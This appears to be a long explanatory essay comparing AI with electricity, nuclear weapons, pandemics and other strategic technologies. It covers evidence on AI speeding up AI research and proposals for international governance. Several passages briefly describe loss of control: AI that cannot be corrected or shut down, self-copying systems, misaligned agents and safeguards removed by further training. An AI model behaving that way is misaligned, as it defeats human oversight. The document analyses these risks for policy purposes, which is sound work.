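Some people who find the alarm about AI overblown group it with earlier alarms about technology. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen calls it a moral panic, like earlier panics over electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes how worry about radio's effect on children gave way to worry about television, then video games, then social media, with researchers starting almost from scratch each time.

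This class consists of alarms, so the outcome to count is how many proved right. Andreessen doesn't count them, and a list of famous panics leaves out warnings that people now remember as correct, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. Even the alarm over electric lighting was justified, and it helped to make electricity safer. In October 1889 the lineman John Feeks died on live wires above a crowd in Manhattan. New Yorkers demanded that the wires go underground, the companies went to court to keep them up, and the city sent out crews to cut them down.

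Successful prevention makes the counting harder still. In the late 1990s programmers feared that software storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs, by a Commerce Department estimate, and very little went wrong. The outcome would have been the same if the danger had been imaginary or if it had been real and the repairs had worked. Doubters point to countries such as Italy, which spent much less and also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and often ran software that its makers had already fixed.

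The ozone layer is an easier case because scientists understood the mechanism. After governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals destroying it, researchers could measure the decline in atmospheric chlorine and calculate what would have happened without the agreement. In a simulation that NASA scientists published in 2009, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. An old warning should therefore be called false only when there is evidence that the danger never existed, and the absence of a disaster is not enough to show that.

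Warnings about AI itself have a short and mixed record. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but that this has not happened. They add that hardly anyone foresaw "AI psychosis", the delusions that some users developed while talking to flattering chatbots.

### Slow change and different kinds of change

One objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, is that a technology can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. Farming, for instance, took thousands of years to spread but altered human life more than electricity did. And unlike electric motors, AI agents choose their own steps towards a goal when they carry out long tasks without supervision.

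Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are only asking people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They call this a very weak claim, and think anyone who accepts that a long causal chain connects capability to impact already agrees with them. But their critics dispute whether AI should be treated like those other technologies, so calling the claim weak does not resolve the disagreement.

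The guide separates the economic case from the safety case. The economic case is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety case is that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor say that one can consistently accept either case and reject the other. So slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is not evidence for the safety case. A system that broke into computers could do great damage even if its victims had never adopted AI.

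The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do. If it will, AI could also take over the learning, managing and reorganising that slow down adoption. An AI that could do a whole office job might use the email and software of the employee it replaced, without anyone having to redesign the office.

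Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even then. In a September 2026 note, he predicts that AI will take over whatever tasks people understand well enough to specify, leaving them the essential but hard-to-formalise work in between. Some barriers are legal or political. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

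### Could AI speed up its own development?

The most serious challenge to the comparison is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do the research faster. Electric motors helped to make other motors but did not design better ones. The blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which this process leads to superintelligence within a few years. He regards self-improvement as the crux and was surprised that the essay barely mentioned it.

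Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the guide that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system and a better design cannot remove them. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement.

By 2026 the concession had moved into the main text. In July, Narayanan told a machine learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). The September note adds that human control could break down in a fully closed loop, where AI develops AI without people. Narayanan considers such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computation used in training. He still denies that it would necessarily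 produce superintelligence.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in November that will study self-improvement, diffusion and the bottlenecks to diffusion. They now write that adapting to advanced AI will require dramatic institutional change. That claim is hard to read as advice to carry on as usual, though it is compatible with the 2025 essay, which said only that keeping control of AI would not need drastic intervention.

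### Evidence from inside the AI companies

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the main estimate, which is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and found no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

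Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. AI gets more capable through larger training runs and better methods. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

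Better methods require labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. In a simple model where the two matter equally, research output is proportional to √(*L* × *C*). If *C* stays the same, two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve.

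On these figures, ten times the labour produced only twice the progress. This is the kind of bottleneck Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and it exists even inside a company that adopts AI as fast as it can, though it did not prevent the doubling. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the result rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks and brings full automation of AI research closer. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and Davidson considers a runaway acceleration far from inevitable.

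Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. The low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, would also be much less startling than a doubling.

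METR's other measure, which is public, is a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models' horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026.

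However, a steady doubling does not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If that pattern holds, models kept up their pace even though the later steps were harder.

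AI models do less well when nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised. But the newest models were borderline above METR's bar for designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

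OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a company report from November 2026, covers tasks that the company's researchers give to AI agents. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, highlights that results varied by type of work, with the agents succeeding at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failing at 75% of the complex coding for running finished models.

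Agents doing real work at OpenAI succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, while the best models on METR's tests do so on tasks of 27 hours. The gap is wider at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, for an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's internal data for the same models. Some of the failed tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI. Even so, estimates that extrapolate from tidy tests to the whole of research should be considerably shorter. A success rate that doubles in seven months is still improving fairly quickly.

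### Evidence from everyone else

Narayanan and Kapoor would not count any of these test results against their framework. The guide explains that they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's confidence in the framework. Events outside the AI companies are the better test.

More than a billion people now use AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and critics of the essay often take such figures as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis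 rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old for AI, but the distinction still holds. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians that the newsletter How to Think About Technology published in November, finds that people are taking up generative AI in a completely ordinary way.

Programming is a stronger test because programmers have adopted AI so fully. Narayanan reports in the September note that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. This supports the view that automating tasks does not by itself transform an industry.

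National productivity figures also look normal. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, which is at the low end of the range of the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but so would many of their opponents, because in a scenario like *AI 2027* the acceleration starts inside a few AI companies and reaches the rest of the economy later. Productivity figures from 1900 would likewise have given little sign of how electricity was about to change factories.

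The evidence of late 2026 therefore favours Narayanan and Kapoor on how fast ordinary businesses change, and their critics on how fast AI research can accelerate. A jump in productivity across ordinary industries within the next few years would be strong evidence against comparing AI with electricity. The comparison would gain support if progress at Anthropic fell back to its old rate once computing power ran short.

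### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, doubt that technical evidence can settle such arguments. Their *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) divides the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to match human intelligence and remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. Strong transformationalists consider this outcome inevitable, while weak ones consider it only likely. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows over the long run. Fisher and Severini consider these questions mainly philosophical and historical.

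A technology tends to improve slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts this but argues that each technology builds on the last, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Someone who compares AI with the electric motor is looking at one of these curves, while Kurzweil is looking at the whole series. Extrapolating from the longer view has produced wrong predictions before. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal production and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

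Narayanan and Kapoor fit neither camp well. They expect AI to transform society, and doubt only that it will do so quickly or escape human control. Their case rests on a reading of history, as Fisher and Severini would predict, and no benchmark can show that the electrification of factories is the right precedent. But Narayanan has said the framework would fail if AI could carry on AI research without people, and METR and the companies can measure whether it can.

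## The case for grouping AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the middle of the range of outcomes they consider possible. Other writers think governments should start from the worst outcome in the range. They group AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics because they believe each could kill a large share of humanity. In *Foreign Policy*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that people reflexively compare AI to electrification and ought to consider it alongside nuclear weapons, whose early years were also marked by brinkmanship and inadequate institutions.

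*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to atomic bombs because both could do catastrophic, irreversible harm. Its examples for AI include autonomous agents whose goals don't match their makers' and people using AI to design pathogens. On this view, it matters little that the two technologies work differently, or that half the economy uses AI while only a few armed forces have atomic bombs.

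Irreversibility matters because societies usually learn from accidents how to control a technology. New York cleared live wires from its streets after one killed a lineman in front of a crowd. A government can't learn that way from a disaster that ends civilisation, so it has to act before one happens, on weaker evidence than it would normally want.

A very large harm can be a serious risk even if it is unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million deaths, which is more than the confirmed deaths from COVID-19.

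Nuclear weapons and pandemics are grouped together because they could cause a catastrophe, so adding AI to the group requires showing that it could cause one too. Hiroshima showed what one nuclear weapon could do, and the 1918 flu killed tens of millions of people. The case that AI could cause a catastrophe still rests mostly on argument, and on the fact that many of the people who build it are worried.

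### The 2023 statement and the officials who repeated it

A campaign by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, made the grouping of AI with pandemics and nuclear war famous. On 30 May 2023 it published a single sentence, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the sentence was meant to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously.

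The sentence is about priorities and gives no probability, so someone could have signed it while believing that an AI catastrophe was much less likely than a nuclear war. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on scale with nuclear war". Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, told reporters that experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". The signatories had not made that claim about the size of the danger.

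European leaders kept the original wording. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), read the sentence to the European Parliament in September. The UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), quoted it in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* in October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. Both used nuclear war to convey how serious the risk was, but took their remedy from climate policy, proposing an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. In the same speech, Sunak also compared AI to electricity and the internet, and promised not to rush to regulate.

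American law already grouped most of these risks before the statement appeared. A 2022 act, now part of the U.S. Code, directs officials who assess catastrophic risks to consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change. PolicyRisk notes that the act also covers risks from emerging technologies. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency commissioned the assessment from the research organisation RAND (2024), and AI was one of the six hazards it covered.

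RAND's chapter on AI returns to nuclear war and pandemics as disasters that AI could make more likely. An official who estimated each hazard separately and added the results could therefore count an AI-assisted pandemic twice. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) makes the related point that AI changes the speed and scale of existing risks and is not simply a new category.

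By 2026 the nuclear comparison had spread well beyond the original signatories. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds it throughout government rhetoric and media coverage. In September, a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general made the comparison, according to AFP (*Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). A day later, Robinson, a former Irish president, and Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world had already managed to govern (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026).

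### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the nuclear age to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched for English-language works in two databases of academic journals, on a preprint server and on the web, then followed up the references. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, engage substantively with a nuclear case or theory, and make a recommendation. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining any nuclear case, and works about extending existing treaties to AI weapons.

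These rules suit a survey of lessons, but they exclude many people who think the comparison is a mistake. The 43 works therefore can't show that nuclear history is a better guide to AI than another history, such as that of aviation. Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address.

| Problem | Nuclear precedent | A lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a technology in its first years | The discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at international control | Spies got through the security around the first atomic bomb, so AI developers should not count on secrecy to give them time for safety work |
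| Rivalry between states | Deterrence and the Cold War | Closely matched competitors may be especially dangerous |
| International institutions and agreements | Nuclear inspections and arms control treaties | Permitted and restricted systems must be easy to tell apart before anyone can verify a limit |
| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set level |

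Hatz argues that researchers use the analogy for three purposes that do not require AI to be much like a bomb. The first is to supply concepts. Under mutual assured destruction, two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors adapted this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for superintelligence because rivals could sabotage the data centres they would need. Borrowing the concept also helps show how the two situations differ. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run that might lead to superintelligence could look much like any other, so a rival might sabotage the wrong one or act too late.

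Researchers also draw lessons about what not to do. In the late 1930s the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their work on fission secret, but a 2015 study in the review finds that his effort had limited or ambiguous success at best. The last use of the comparison is to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. Serious statesmen once considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as absurd.

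### An international agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the institution researchers most often propose copying. Guterres said in 2023 that he would look favourably on an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, because the IAEA was a solid, knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also pointed to it, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

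The IAEA works by accounting for nuclear material. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to build them, and must declare its uranium and plutonium to the agency. Inspectors check the records, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb and designs its checks to detect the loss of that much. The system works because nobody knows how to make a nuclear weapon without one of these materials, and producing them takes large, specialised plants.

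Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to the scarce materials needed for a nuclear bomb. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that a bomb and a large language model both need scarce physical inputs, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Few companies can make the most advanced chips. An agency could in principle keep a register of these chips, inspect the data centres that hold them and ask what the largest training runs are for. One study in Hatz's review compares this with nuclear arms control and concludes that verifying an AI treaty could become about as hard as checks governments have already managed, if they focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance. Martin and Kelly (November 2026) likewise argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing the most advanced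 AI can be verified and independently audited.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons starts to fail when an inspector has to tell safe uses from dangerous ones. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a weapon normally needs about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. Chips have no comparable property to measure. Klyman and Piliero point out that the same model that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, so even a full inspection of the hardware would not show whether the work was peaceful.

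Chips also give off no radiation, so they are harder to find than uranium. The biggest training runs are still hard to hide, because they need data centres that draw as much power as a city, but smaller collections of chips are easier to hide and will become more capable. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium in a basic bomb, whereas researchers keep finding ways to get the same AI performance from less computation. An agency that monitored training runs above a certain size would therefore have to keep lowering that threshold. In the 1990s, by contrast, the US government had to keep raising its export threshold for high-performance computers.

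The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, because it is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study of computing power Hatz reviews, acknowledge that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to this. A country that wants a second bomb needs a second supply of plutonium. Someone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy calls an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

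An AI agency would also face different politics from the IAEA. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises, which include the United States and China, to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An AI agency would have to start with those two countries, because the most advanced developers are there. The IAEA has also struggled with countries determined to cheat. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under inspection, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

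Chips could therefore help an agency monitor large training runs before a model exists, but they would give it much less control once the weights had leaked or a company had published them.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed to give them up. The idea came from a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, whose advisers were led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. They did not trust inspection alone, because a country with its own enrichment plant could divert material before inspectors noticed. The committee proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work. Countries could still do safe work, such as research with small reactors. A country that ran an enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave.

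Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added that violators should face punishment, and that no great power should be able to veto it. The United States would hand over its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

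Zaidi and Dafoe, whose 2021 history Hatz summarises, blame the plan's failure on growing hostility between the superpowers, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 RAND study that Hatz also covers, stress that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that preserves one country's lead. An American proposal to freeze AI development while American companies were ahead would face this objection.

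The Non-Proliferation Treaty complicates the lesson, because it was unequal too. It let five countries keep their bombs while the other members gave up the right to build any, yet nearly every country joined. The others got something in return, including help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible because by then the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb. On that reading, the United States and China are unlikely to agree on AI until both feel threatened by the same thing.

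Inferring much from one failure is risky. Stalin already had a bomb programme in 1946 and might have rejected any plan that let foreigners inspect it, however fair. If so, the unfairness of Baruch's version made little difference. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they are working from a single case. The evidence better supports their more modest conclusion that a shock on the scale of Hiroshima can make governments seriously consider ideas that would normally seem extreme, though only for a few years.

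### Four objections and how far Hatz answers them

Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is mostly software built by private companies, and that experts dispute its risks. A country can give up nuclear weapons without damaging its hospitals or offices, but giving up AI would harm them. Governments ran the first bomb programmes and could order scientists to keep quiet. But in 2023, companies produced 51 notable machine learning models and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. They add that nuclear rules were a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that AI has not yet caused mass deaths.

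Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. If inspections that worked for plutonium would fail for software, that is worth knowing before anyone builds an agency. A concept such as deterrence can also help explain a rivalry even when the weapons are quite different.

Hatz's argument is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it is less useful to an official who wants to know how dangerous AI is, because deterrence theory could clarify a contest over even a harmless technology if the rivals believed it was decisive. Learning from past failures also requires more similarity between the past and the present than Hatz's argument suggests, since a failed policy is a warning only if the cause of the failure is still present. Soviet spying, for example, is a useful precedent for AI companies because stolen weights or research would also let a rival catch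 up.

The first three objections give reasons to doubt that nuclear-style inspection or secrecy would work on AI, but a technology that is privately built, digital and useful in every office could still kill millions of people. Only the dispute over the risks bears directly on whether AI belongs in the group. Studies of nuclear institutions can't resolve that dispute, because it depends on what AI systems can do and whether people can control them.

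### What the pandemic comparison adds

Pandemics resemble some of the feared AI disasters more closely than nuclear war does, particularly loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Yet people who group AI with both usually say much more about nuclear war than about pandemics.

A pandemic can start without anyone intending it. A nuclear war could begin with a false alarm, but someone would still have to order the launch, and no nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. But dangerous germs have escaped from laboratories whose staff were trying to protect people from them. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, caught the disease and died. The SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004. An AI developer that lost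 control of a system would probably, like those laboratories, have good intentions and inadequate precautions.

A virus also copies itself, which a bomb does not. Once it is spreading, the authorities can eliminate it only by finding every copy. Makrehchi notes that AI models spread cheaply after their weights are released, and a system that could copy itself to new computers would be even harder to recall. The comparison has limits, since a virus needs only a host, while a large model needs expensive chips and electricity. Defenders could therefore look for unexplained use of computing power or cut off access to it.

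Biology also offers different rules to copy. Klyman and Piliero suggest that companies should assess the risks of powerful models in secure facilities before releasing them, much as scientists must for experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. They also mention the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a possible model, but concede that no global agency carries out inspections or enforces it. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

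Preparedness is another argument for the grouping. Hendrycks argued in the 2023 press release that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", and that governments should set up institutions for AI before it too catches them off guard. Officials, though, had been thinking about pandemics for years. The UK's risk register had long ranked pandemic flu among the gravest threats to the country, and an international index in 2019 rated the United States and Britain the two best-prepared countries in the world. Both then suffered heavy losses. The UK's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed flu and paid too little attention to stopping a new virus from spreading.

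That case supports Hendrycks on the need to prepare, but it also shows that putting a threat on an official list may achieve little. British planners identified the right broad category but planned for only one threat within it. Officials could make the same mistake with AI if they have nuclear war in mind and so prepare for a single sudden disaster.

### Low probabilities and high stakes

An official who accepts this grouping can plan for a catastrophe without thinking it likely. Sunak told his audience not to lose sleep over losing control of AI and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had to act because the consequences would be so serious, and he then announced a government institute to test new models. Governments already treat nuclear accidents and severe pandemics this way, and the approach corrects the main omission in the electricity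 comparison.

This reasoning is dangerous because it has no limit. If the possible loss is human extinction, even a tiny probability can seem to justify any sacrifice, and nobody has measured the probability for AI. *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. It proposes a closer comparison, nuclear winter, which is the cooling and failed harvests that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war.

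The grouping can also make secrecy and state control seem natural. In 1946 Congress made the US government the sole owner of the country's bomb material and imposed strict secrecy on information about weapons. Someone who thinks of AI as the next atomic bomb may find it reasonable to keep research secret or put it under government control, and Americans who call for a new Manhattan Project draw on the same history. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that people who warn of existential risk push for centralised control. But their evidence about what officials conclude is thin, because they studied only one text from this camp, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt or strictly limit the development of superintelligence.

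Nuclear history also contains arguments against centralisation. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy damaged the American government's own deliberations and the trust it needed for an agreement. Gibbons points out that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and that the heads of a few AI companies likewise make decisions that could eventually harm millions. Gibbons finds the comparison useful because it shows the danger of leaving such choices to one person. That is an argument for more checks on whoever is in charge, including the state.

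### Do warnings of extinction crowd out everyday harms?

Many critics fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Guterres raised this worry in the briefing where he compared AI to nuclear war, and he spent most of his opening remarks on online hate and lies. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) accused the technology world of being too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real crisis between two nuclear powers.

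The best test so far contradicts the critics, at least for the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

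Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), writing as campaigners, reach a compatible conclusion. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If warnings of extinction hardly hold the public's attention, they are unlikely to draw much of it away from other AI issues.

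The Zurich experiments do not settle the matter for governments, although the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats them as settling it. The participants read a few headlines and answered questions, and they could worry about every risk at once without giving anything up. A ministry has a limited number of staff, and an official who spends the week on extreme risks has less time for biased hiring software. Researchers would have to look at agendas, staffing and budgets to find out whether that happens.

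## The case for grouping AI with other strategic technologies

National security officials often group AI with quantum computing, hypersonic missiles and advanced computer chips. These technologies work quite differently, but officials expect the country that leads in them to have the stronger armed forces and economy. They worry mostly that a rival will have better AI than they do, and less about the harm to everyone that most concerns people who compare AI to nuclear weapons.

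### How the White House compiles its list

The US government calls such fields "critical and emerging technologies". The White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020) defined them as technologies that the National Security Council had judged critical, or potentially critical, to American military, intelligence or economic advantage. Departments and agencies told the council's staff which fields mattered to their work, and the staff published 20 of them in alphabetical order.

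The White House science office then made the process more formal. Experts from 18 departments, agencies and White House offices spent a year on the second list, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022). The 18 included the departments of Defense, Energy, Commerce, State and Agriculture, as well as NASA and the National Security Agency. Each expert proposed the subfields that their organisation thought might be critical. The same 18 bodies contributed to the third version, the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024).

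| Version | Areas | Notable contents | Closest entry to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | Agriculture, public health and conventional weapons | None, as the list had no subfields |
| 2022 | 19 | Separate headings for hypersonics, directed energy and renewable energy; agriculture and public health gone | "Safe and/or secure AI" |
| 2024 | 18 | New headings for cybersecurity and for navigation and timing | Technologies for AI safety, trust, security and responsible use |
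| 2026 | 14 | AI merged with autonomous systems; renewable energy and gas turbines gone, nuclear energy kept | "Interpretability and control" |

A list compiled this way records what agencies wanted on it at the time. In 2022, "networked sensors and sensing" had its own heading with nothing under it, although another heading covered nearly the same thing. Post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that a quantum computer could not break, was on the 2022 list, missing in 2024 and back in 2026, although it was still needed in 2024.

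The 2026 revision also changed the list's purpose. In 2022 and 2024, the council had warned readers not to treat it as a list of priorities for policy or funding. The White House dropped that warning and told agencies to give each area "a dedicated focus on maintaining U.S. leadership" in their research. It also promised more detailed plans for each technology, but did not name the bodies that had contributed.

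Even the earlier versions had practical uses. The American Institute of Physics reports that the White House used the list to help attract foreign scientists by easing visas for experts in the listed fields. A law firm's alert, *White House Strategy on Critical and Emerging Technologies Previews Regulation* (2020), noted that the first list might also affect export controls, because Congress had told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging" technologies that needed them.

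### The European list

The EU published its own list in October 2023. The *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023) gives three criteria for choosing technologies: how far a technology could transform other sectors, whether it has both civil and military uses, and whether people could use it to violate human rights. The European Commission chose ten areas and asked member states to help assess the four most sensitive first: chips, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. The *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas* (2023) describes AI mainly in terms of computing and data analysis, and puts hypersonics under space and propulsion.

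The European procedure looks more like a risk assessment than the American one does. The Commission asked assessors to estimate how likely each harm was and how badly it would affect the EU, and said it had not decided on any remedy. But the assessors were to study only "technology security and technology leakage", meaning roughly that others might steal or acquire European technology and use it against the EU. The results were to be classified, so outsiders can't check whether the likelihood estimates are based on past cases.

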